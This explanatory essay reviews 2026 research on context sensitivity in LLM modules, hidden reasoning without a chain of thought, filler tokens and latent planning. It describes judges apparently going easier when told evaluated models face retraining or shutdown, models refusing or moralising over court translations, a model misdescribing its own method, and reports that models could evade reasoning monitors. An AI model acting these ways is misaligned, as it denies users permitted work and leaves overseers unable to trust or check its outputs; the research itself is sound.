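Putting only one message in each prompt removes the neighbouring messages but leaves the instructions, to which designers often add remarks. For example, someone might tell the sorter that a FAULT label entitles the customer to a free visit from an engineer, which may be true but has no bearing on whether a message describes a fault.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested remarks of this kind on judges, language models that grade other models' output. They collected 1,520 responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a benchmark of general quality. The responses were harmless, subtly harmful, openly harmful or refusals. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant."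 The other three each added a different notice about consequences: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down for good, or high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

The judges were more lenient with the notice than without it, especially on subtly harmful responses. In the largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B labeled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after the notice about wide deployment. It was the only one of the three judges that writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the notice in any condition. The researchers conclude that the judges were "faking" the evaluation and that reading the reasoning can't reveal it.

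For subtly harmful HarmBench responses, the share judged unsafe fell in all nine combinations of judge and notice, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. Elsewhere the pattern is weaker than the paper's summary figures suggest. The paper reports that 58 of 72 results on the two safety benchmarks were lenient, but this count includes results with no change. In the full tables, the unsafe rate falls in 46 cases and stays the same in ten, for a total of 56, not 58, and it rises in the other 16. Nearly all the consistency comes from HarmBench, since on WildGuard the rate fell in 16 cases and rose in 13. The paper also reports average shifts of about −2.5 to −3 points for the Qwen judge across both benchmarks, but these are the averages for HarmBench alone. With WildGuard included, they are about −1 point.

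The shifts are also small in absolute terms. A drop of 9.8 points is about fifteen responses out of 150. The total of 18,240 judgments allows only one per response, judge and condition, and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed between two identical runs. The appendix reports larger shifts, including −12.5 points for DeepSeek-V3 on MT-Bench and −30 points in a case with only about ten responses.

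Calling this faking implies that the judge had a reason to report a different assessment from the one it made. If the reason were to protect the model under evaluation, the threat of permanent shutdown should have had the strongest effect, as Gupta and colleagues predicted. On average, it had a weaker effect than the threat of retraining. They also predicted that a notice about deployment to millions would make judges stricter, but most of the shifts were lenient. That result has more than one possible explanation, since a judge protecting the model might also be lenient there because a high score gets the model deployed. Ordinary prompt sensitivity explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. On that account, a notice headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" changes the probabilities, which is most likely to change the verdict on a borderline response.

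The experiment can't separate the two accounts, because none of the four prompts adds an irrelevant notice of similar length. Finding no matches in the written reasoning doesn't settle it either, since a search for set phrases misses paraphrases, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. A count of exactly zero is also odd, because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear occasionally by chance in thousands of comments on harmful requests. It would be worth checking that the search worked. The judges are also models from 2024 and early 2025, so the shifts may not be the same size in current models.

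A sorter isn't a separable module if a remark unrelated to its criterion can change its borderline verdicts. This is true whether or not there was a motive, so the designer doesn't need to settle what caused the shifts.

### Context that ought to count

Some context should change a model's answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, make over 1.2 million choices between two options. For example, a model chose which of two countries has the more interesting culture, either when asked directly or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The researchers compared each model's country preferences on each question between every pair of these settings, and found a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons.

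Rewording the question had a significant effect in 10% of comparisons. Changing the temperature had one in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce. The group ran both checks only on Llama-3.3-70B, where the setting made a difference in 37% of cases. Questions of fact were affected less, but 31% of comparisons still differed on which country is more democratic or has the higher life expectancy.

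In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving a life and receiving a million dollars, and the researchers calculated how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. For the median pair, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio compares only the extremes of five estimates, and the typical gap between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The broad ranking of all 50 outcomes hardly changed.

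Some of this variation is reasonable, since a Reddit post and a school essay have different readers, and a person hired to write both might choose different examples. But it causes a problem for someone who tests a module with bare questions and then uses it inside a larger writing task, because the test results may not carry over. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question is itself a setting with its own tendencies, not a neutral average of the others.

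*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) goes further by adding details to the item itself. Each item was a moral dilemma with a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. The variations spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victim's suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed shifted the same way, by 8 to 12 points, so ignoring these details would make a model less like a human judge without making it more reliable.

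Spelled-out benefits changed most models' answers more than any other detail did, while the people in the survey reacted more to family ties and suffering. How well a model agreed with people on the plain dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether it agreed with them on how the details should change the answer.

Separability therefore depends on which parts of the prompt the designer decides should affect the answer. For the sorter, the customer's message and the label definitions should affect it, but the other messages and the free engineer's visit should not.

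### Judges that keep to their own definitions

A module can also fail by ignoring context that it was told to use. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to label requests safe or unsafe according to a written policy, and then changed the policy. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive topic was unsafe. The new policies required different labels for more than 15% of the items in a set of requests in four languages, but the judges changed their labels for about 5%.

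Leaving out the policy barely changed the models' accuracy under the standard policy. They had evidently been applying their own definition, which happened to match the written one.

Most of the judges labelled everything correctly when the policy was that only ball sports are unsafe, so the problem wasn't a general inability to follow instructions. The exceptions were the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which mislabelled 15–45% of the harmful requests that this policy classed as safe. The group also kept the policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety. The judges then followed the changed policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly.

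The judges did use new information when they had little to begin with. For requests with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations that belonged to other requests did not noticeably lower the score. This is some evidence that not all added text changes a judge's answers, although the average score can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions, as happened with batching.

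A model may thus apply a definition that a label's name suggests but the designer didn't write. Suppose the telephone company wants complaints about the rental charge for a router under FAULT, because the repair team handles router returns. Even if the instructions say so, the model may choose BILLING because the messages are about money. Alloula and colleagues' result suggests trying neutral labels such as A, B and C, which ordinary code can translate back into queue names. They tested this only on safety, where models are trained especially heavily, so label names might matter less for telephone bills.

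### Refusals and warnings in a translation

Safety training also affects tasks that require no judgement about safety. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases contain detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) used 100 passages from the court's public rulings to make 5,200 prompts in French, German, Italian and English. They ran each prompt three times on five open models similar to those the court uses.

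Llama 3.3 refused to translate in 6.4% of cases, and GPT-OSS refused to write 14.7% of the summaries. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 did neither on any prompt. The group chose the passages for their severity, so the rates for the court's ordinary work would be lower. The differences between the models are more useful than the rates, because they mean that this behaviour comes from how a developer trained a model and not from language models as such.

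Whether a model refused also depended on details unrelated to the passage. Llama refused 13.6% of the time when translating into French and 1.9% when translating into German. Both models that refused did so more often when the instruction was in the passage's language rather than the target language. About 27% of the variation came from random sampling, so asking again would sometimes have produced the translation.

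Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models refuse innocent requests because these share wording with the harmful requests used in training. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with the wording of those requests, including wording that is harmless in itself. In a small example from *Safety Tax* (2025), a reasoning model with extra refusal training declined to translate a swear word into Spanish and offered to suggest something more respectful.

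The sorter could do the same. If a customer reports a fault and adds that he'll strangle whoever designed the router, the sorter might return an apology or a helpline number where the code expects a label. The code would detect that error, but a translation with a paragraph of moral comment at the top looks finished, and Wuhrmann and colleagues worry that court staff could take such comments as attempts to sway them.

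They tried two remedies on Llama, changing the prompt and abliteration. In a trial of 500 prompts, each run once, a single sentence saying that the model was working for the court halved the refusals. A longer prompt that explicitly permitted the model to handle sensitive material reduced refusals less, but removed many of the disclaimers. Abliteration alters the model's weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. It cut refusals from 6.8% to zero but left most of the disclaimers, and it made the model much more willing to help anyone else with harmful requests.

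### Keeping the items apart

The dependable way to stop one customer's message from affecting another's label is to put one message in each prompt. This costs less than it seems to. A service can store its work on a prefix, the part of the prompt that is the same every time, and charge a reduced rate for reusing it. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in one message, k the number of messages in a batch and c the reduced rate as a fraction of the full price. Ignoring the output and the cost of storing the prefix, Xie and Alanwar give the cost per message as

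one message per prompt, stored prefix: cS + L

batch, no stored prefix: S/k + L

batch, stored prefix: cS/k + L.

If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each message takes 50, and stored text is charged at a tenth of the normal rate, a message sent alone with a stored prefix costs as much as 150 tokens at the normal rate. In a batch of 25, each message costs as much as 90 tokens without a stored prefix and 54 with one. A message sent alone without a stored prefix would cost the full 1,050. On a company's own server the reduced rate is close to zero, so batching saves almost nothing once the prefix is stored. Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth or less of the normal rate on their current models, but only for prefixes above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, which a simple sorter's instructions might not reach. The shared text must also come before the message, as it already does in the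 sorter's prompt.

A company that controls the model can keep several messages in one prompt and isolate them with an attention mask. Attention lets the network draw on earlier tokens when it processes a token, and a mask blocks chosen connections. For separability, each message and its verdict must have access only to the instructions and that message. The position numbers and keys given to the model must also not depend on the message's place in the list. Some existing designs mask the items from one another but let the answer draw on all of them, so one message can still affect another's verdict.

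If the company batches anyway, it can measure the effect without human labels. It would grade each message in a sample alone and in two different random batches, count how many labels differ, and compare that with the number that change when it only renames the keys. Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting these figures along with accuracy. Hida and colleagues advise anyone screening studies to run an initial sample one study at a time, because the effect varied so much between reviews.

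Masks and separate prompts don't help with a remark in the instructions, because the model is meant to read every message together with the instructions. The designer can leave out anything irrelevant to the label, and can test a doubtful sentence by running the same sample with and without it. Rules that depart from the ordinary meaning of a label need a separate test, using messages on which the company's definition and the ordinary one give different answers. If the two definitions agree on every message in the sample, a sorter that ignores the company's rule would still get a perfect score.

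## Reasoning in a module that may only answer

The sorter must answer with only one label. Designers often use a rule like this to make a module non-reasoning, because the reasoning people see from a language model is its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. The rule removes that text, but a model can still do a fair amount of reasoning before its first token.

A chain of thought is ordinary output. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produces its reasoning as the same kind of text as its answer, with special markers separating the two. The "reasoning effort" setting is a line in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", which the model learned in training to respond to. Switching reasoning off therefore changes the tokens the model produces but not the network that computes them.

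Telling a model to give only an answer doesn't always stop it from reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told two Claude models to write a row of numbers and then give only an answer. Opus 4.5 reasoned in words in about 60% of its outputs, and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. When the researchers started Opus 4.5's reply with "Answer:", it reasoned in fewer than 1% of outputs. The interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this.

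### Where the computation happens

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The network keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer updates these states. Attention lets each token use information from earlier tokens, so information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can't return to a lower layer within one forward pass. Writing a token can carry information back to the bottom of the stack, where the next pass reads that token.

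A forward pass can thus do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in a row. With enough processors, adding eight numbers takes three rounds: four sums, then two, then one. Doubling the count adds one round. Other calculations are harder to split up, such as starting with 27 and, fifty times over, halving the number if it is even or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are of little use.

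Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of dependent operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For the function *f* that the network computes in that interval, it is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of the longest path through C,

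where C can be any circuit of manageable size that computes *f*, and each operation in it takes at most two numbers. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so the three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, the bound on a text of T tokens is 6,036 + 10 log₂ T. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 6,206. Doubling the length of the text adds only 10.

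One of these operations may be a single addition, so the bound doesn't amount to 6,000 steps of reasoning. It also doesn't measure how much of the depth a trained model uses well. It does show why a longer prompt lets a model do more work in parallel but adds hardly any sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems have no shallow solution, so a model should struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

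### How much fits into an answer

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measures how hard a question a model can answer without writing any steps. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. To keep the models from reasoning in text, it uses a prompt written for each benchmark and restricts the form of the output.

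The team measured a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks included these times, and the team ran small trials with people to get them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. As a second measure, the team gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an older model that writes out its reasoning, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

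A model's success rate falls as questions get longer, and the team fitted a logistic curve to this fall. If *t* is the human time, one way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls. When t equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* were three minutes and *b* were 1, the model would solve 80% of the questions that take a person 45 seconds and 20% of those that take 12 minutes.

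GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). The interval for the time horizon covers yearly growth from less than half to more than fourfold. METR, an evaluation organisation, had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks when models could reason in writing. The two trends coincided until GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning.

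A person needs a few seconds to sort a customer's message, so the sorter's job lies well inside a horizon of three minutes.

The horizon is only a rough guide to reasoning. Some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, and a model can recall a fact without reasoning. The estimated human times may also be wrong, but this would affect the three-minute figure more than the trend. If every estimate were twice too long, every model's horizon would be half as long as reported, but the doubling time would stay the same. The team found roughly the same trend using only questions with measured human times. On the other hand, forcing a short answer from a model trained to reason at length may lower its score, which is one reason the team calls its figures a lower bound.

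A newer model may also have overtaken them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *astra is hard to monitor* describes it as much better than its predecessor at working without a chain of thought. The commentary also discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, a design that passes the internal state through some of the layers repeatedly. This adds sequential steps without adding text, which loosens the limit that makes written reasoning necessary.

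### Facts that depend on one another

Random arithmetic avoids the problem of remembered answers. Baherwani and colleagues tested models on nested expressions such as ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. Opus 4.5 got 45.8% of them right without writing any intermediate steps.

Chains of facts test something closer to everyday reasoning. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines a chain of *k* facts by

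eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1,

where each relation *r* leads from one entity *e* to the next. The entities between the first and the last are called bridge entities. For the question "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?", the bridge entity is Chandigarh and the answer is *h*.

Models often fail such questions even when they can answer both halves separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a model may retrieve the right bridge entity but not use it in its later layers. One possible explanation is that the layers that could look up the spelling of Chandigarh come before the layer in which the name appears, so they cannot use it. Biran and others tested a similar idea by copying the internal state from a late layer back into an early one. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026)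 reports that this corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers. Writing "Chandigarh" in a chain of thought similarly makes the name available from the first layer.

A right answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because, as *Layer-Order Inversion* notes, the model might have stored the whole chain as one fact. So Brauer and colleagues also used equations with random numbers and made-up variable names. A simple example would be to find 3*da* − 79 when *ab* is 51 and *da* is 2*ab* − 21. Reaching the answer, 164, takes four operations, and each one after the first needs the previous result. DeepSeek V3, a large open model, solved 31% of their problems with no written steps.

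### Why dots can help

DeepSeek V3 solved 61% of the same problems when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Tokens like these, which are the same for every question and carry no information about it, are called filler tokens. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that recent commercial models benefit from them without special training, and also from having the question repeated. Earlier experiments had found either no gain in commercial models or a gain only after training models to use filler tokens.

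| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying two 4-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Adding two retrieved facts | 27.3% | 35.6% | Brauer and colleagues |
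| Gemini 3 Pro | Chain of three facts | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt, cited by Brauer and colleagues |

Every added token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers. A filler token after the question can process information from the question and pass the result to the answer. Filler adds parallel computation but almost no extra sequential steps, because information still only moves up through the layers. Repeating the question may also help, because even the first word of the second copy can draw on the whole question, including the words that came after it in the first copy.

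Filler might produce this gain even if the model doesn't use it to work on the question, because extra tokens also shift the position of the answer and change how the model's attention is spread. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by preventing the filler tokens from attending to any earlier text. The model's accuracy at multiplication was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with normal filler and 60.7% with filler that couldn't attend to the question, so work on the question at the filler tokens can't explain that gain. In Opus 4.5, however, filler helped only when it came after the question, as one would expect if the filler tokens need access to the question.

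Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence, from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used the logit lens, which takes the internal state at a given layer and position and shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the row of dots, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. In the problems the model got wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

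Researchers may be able to read a number from the internal state even if the model doesn't use it to answer, so they also swapped states between questions. They took 500 pairs of questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", in which the fact differed but the number to add was the same, and replaced the states at one question's filler tokens with those from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer. The filler tokens therefore carry part of the calculation in these models, on these tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Opus 4.5, and the masking result for Qwen is a reason not to assume that every gain works this way.

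Not every gain is real. Opus 4.6 appears to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in most of the runs. Baherwani and colleagues excluded those runs, and the problems that remained may well have been easier.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether filler characters, such as spaces and full stops, help models answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points, and smaller models tended to gain more. This is evidence against the view that only the largest recent models can use filler, unless multiple-choice questions benefit for some other reason.

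Filler can also lower accuracy. After a list of animal names, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 90.6% to 0% on multiplication, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long replies. Fixed text that a module has to write before its answer can affect the result, just as an irrelevant remark in the instructions can. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* had models write the same phrase up to 240 times before answering an arithmetic problem, and found modest gains in the Claude models. A module that has to begin with a standard header gets a few extra positions before its answer in the same way, though the sorter, which outputs only a label, does not.

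### Work that still needs written steps

Banning the chain of thought removes much of a model's ability. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models can solve more than 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning but cannot solve five-digit ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a similar boundary by cutting off models' written reasoning at different points. On school maths problems in languages such as French and Chinese, the models gave the correct answer about a fifth of the time with no written reasoning. On problems from the AIME, a difficult competition for school students, they rarely reached the answer before writing out most of their reasoning.

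Some researchers don't consider what remains after the ban to be reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a kind of search in which a system selects intermediate steps and stops when conditions that depend on the input are met. A forward pass is poorly suited to such a search because it runs through the same layers for an easy message as for a hard one. They also argue that a right answer alone is weak evidence of reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues instead that reasoning happens mainly in the internal states and that the written text expresses only part of it.

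On the first definition, the sorter nearly meets the third requirement because it answers in a token or two. But a designer who asks for a non-reasoning module usually wants its output to follow from the input by a rule that someone could state and check. If a model finds two numbers, adds them and reports only the sum, the designer can't check the steps in between, whether or not they count as reasoning.

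### What a module could compute and what it does compute

All these tests give the model a problem and reward it for finding the solution. They measure how much a module could work out unseen, but a module that sorts telephone messages doesn't need most of that capacity. Ward and colleagues also distinguish the capacity from its use, and they don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

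Whether a model works something out in advance also depends on whether it has to. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examined two-step problems such as a = 4 + b, b = 7 − 2, with Qwen2.5-7B writing out its steps. The model seems to work out *b* as it writes, because changing the part of the internal state that would hold a precomputed *b* barely changed the *b* that it wrote, although another test gave an unclear result. Without the written steps, the model has to find *b* internally or take a shortcut, so forbidding a chain of thought may move some of the computation inside the model.

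On other questions, the answer can be available before the model writes out its reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B on a question whose answer was Canberra. At the question mark, "Canberra" was already the top candidate from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. Both models are small, and the Canberra case is a single example, so neither result is strong evidence of how often such cases occur.

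A module might also do a second task while it does the first. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 in the system prompt to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two four-digit numbers was odd. A product is odd only if both numbers are, so the model needed to check only their last digits. It still followed the rule in only 33.5% of the cases where it applied, or 44.5% with filler. When the rule concerned the remainder after division by three, it succeeded about 10% of the time even with filler. Its poor performance on a task it was told to do suggests that this model had little capacity for unseen side tasks during a hard calculation, although sorting a message leaves more capacity than multiplication does.

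Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of written reasoning under adversarial conditions, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The sorter's task needs little reasoning. Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade the monitor, so this too is evidence of capacity.

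Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes' worth of thought might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt that it is enough for complex long-term plans. A sorter could in principle make either decision before it writes BILLING.

Banning written reasoning also has drawbacks for the designer. A model might label a customer's message about a double charge and a dead box more accurately if it could first write down what the customer is asking for. That text, even if incomplete, would also give a reviewer more to examine than the label alone.

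Someone who runs an open model can recover part of the missing record from its internal states. Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that lists the tokens the logit lens finds most often at the filler positions, then uses another language model to infer what the first one was computing. The procedure identified the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of the cases that the first model had answered correctly, without being given the right values. It needs access to the internal states, which providers of closed models don't give. It also works best for values with names, such as cities or numbers, since an aim or an intention has no single token to look for.

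## Planning inside the model's activations

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for a word it will write later. If its activations (internal states) at the end of a question already represent the main word of the answer, the model can use them through attention while writing the words before that one. Researchers call planning that happens in the activations, without being written down, latent planning.

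Language models are trained to predict only the next token, but the right next token sometimes depends on later words. Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the noun after the article will be "accountant" 70% of the time and "bookkeeper" 30%. The best prediction for the article is then 70% "an" and 30% "a". A model can't work that out without some estimate of the noun, so training it to predict the next token can also teach it to anticipate later words.

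### Predicting a word and causing it

The easiest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small statistical model that takes activations as input and predicts something about the text. If a probe can use the activations at the end of a line to predict a word eight tokens later, those activations contained information about the word before the model wrote it.

Predicting a model's future tokens by probing its activations isn't enough to show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes and the logit lens can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) describes how this could happen in rhyming verse. If attention copies the last word of a line into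 the model's state at the line break after it, a probe will find the rhyme there even if no later step uses the copy.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Brauer and colleagues did when they swapped states between questions. Researchers can also set part of a state to zero or amplify it. If a model that was about to write "rabbit" writes "habit" instead, the part they changed was helping to produce "rabbit".

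A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used one internal path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit. When asked for its method, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school.

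### The accountant example

Hanna and Ameisen accept a claim of latent planning only if an internal representation meets two conditions. Let *n* be the number of input tokens and *t* the planned word or concept.

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write *t* at position n + k, where k > 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits *t*.

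Position n + 1 is the next token, so requiring k > 1 excludes ordinary next-token prediction. A module that drafts replies or summaries can plan in this sense, but a sorter that outputs a single-token label can't, because it writes nothing before the label.

Backward planning is the harder condition to meet, because the representation of a later word must also shape the words before it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is only forward planning, because the representation doesn't shape the next word, "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

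Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences where a small word depends on a later one. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14B model did the same for "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an", and the two smallest never did.

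The smaller models can make mistakes even when they work out the later word. In a second set of sentences, of the form "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb depends on the number that follows. Models below 14B could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

To find what drives the choice of article, the pair used transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that imitate one component of each layer while keeping most of their own values at zero. If h is the component's input, the transcoder computes

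z = f(W₁h + b₁), h′ = W₂z + b₂,

where h′ approximates the component's output, *f* is a fixed function, and the W and b terms are numbers learned in training. Each entry of z is called a feature. Few features are active at once, so a person can often work out what one represents from the texts that activate it most. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article, and they activated other features that promote "an".

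Setting the planning features to zero made the models less accurate on sentences where they had correctly written "an". Multiplying the same features by five on sentences where they had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and a good guess without any plan. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

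A simpler explanation than planning is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the model represents the two tokens in similar ways. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so much of it must pass through intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen consider this much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning.

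### Rhyming couplets

The first causal evidence for latent planning in a language model came from poetry. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that rhymed and made sense. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also helped produce the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line had no comparison, so the planned word had been shaping the grammar of the original.

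The team then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the whole line prepares for its ending. In another poem, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", which hardly prepares for "green". Both lines count toward the 70%, so that figure measures forward planning (choosing the last word in advance). The evidence for backward planning (writing the line to lead up to that word) is a set of examples, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

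Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen3, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it planned little when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features representing that position became active, and attention then retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

The two researchers next weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, the researchers took second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both cases, so the words written under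 the change had not made it more likely.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. Let x̄₁ be the average activation at one position over first lines with the original rhyme, and x̄₂ the average over first lines with the target rhyme. The steering vector is

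s = 1.5 × (x̄₂ − x̄₁),

and the researchers add it at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models reached the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

To test for backward planning, the team deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. If the model tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" even without a first line to rhyme with, the second line itself leads to the rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyming sound more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original.

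Ma and Rui asked where the model keeps the information it uses. In 14 models from three families, they took pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied one token's state from one run into the other. They tested the last word and the line break separately. The table shows how often four of those models then rhymed with the line the state came from.

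| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, copying the activations at the line break produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of cases, but probes could predict the rhyme from those activations in the largest model of every family. Someone relying on probes alone would have concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B plan the rhyme at the line break, even though the activations there have almost no effect on it. The percentages are rough, since each comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples per pair, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be due to the small sample.

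### Models, definitions and tests

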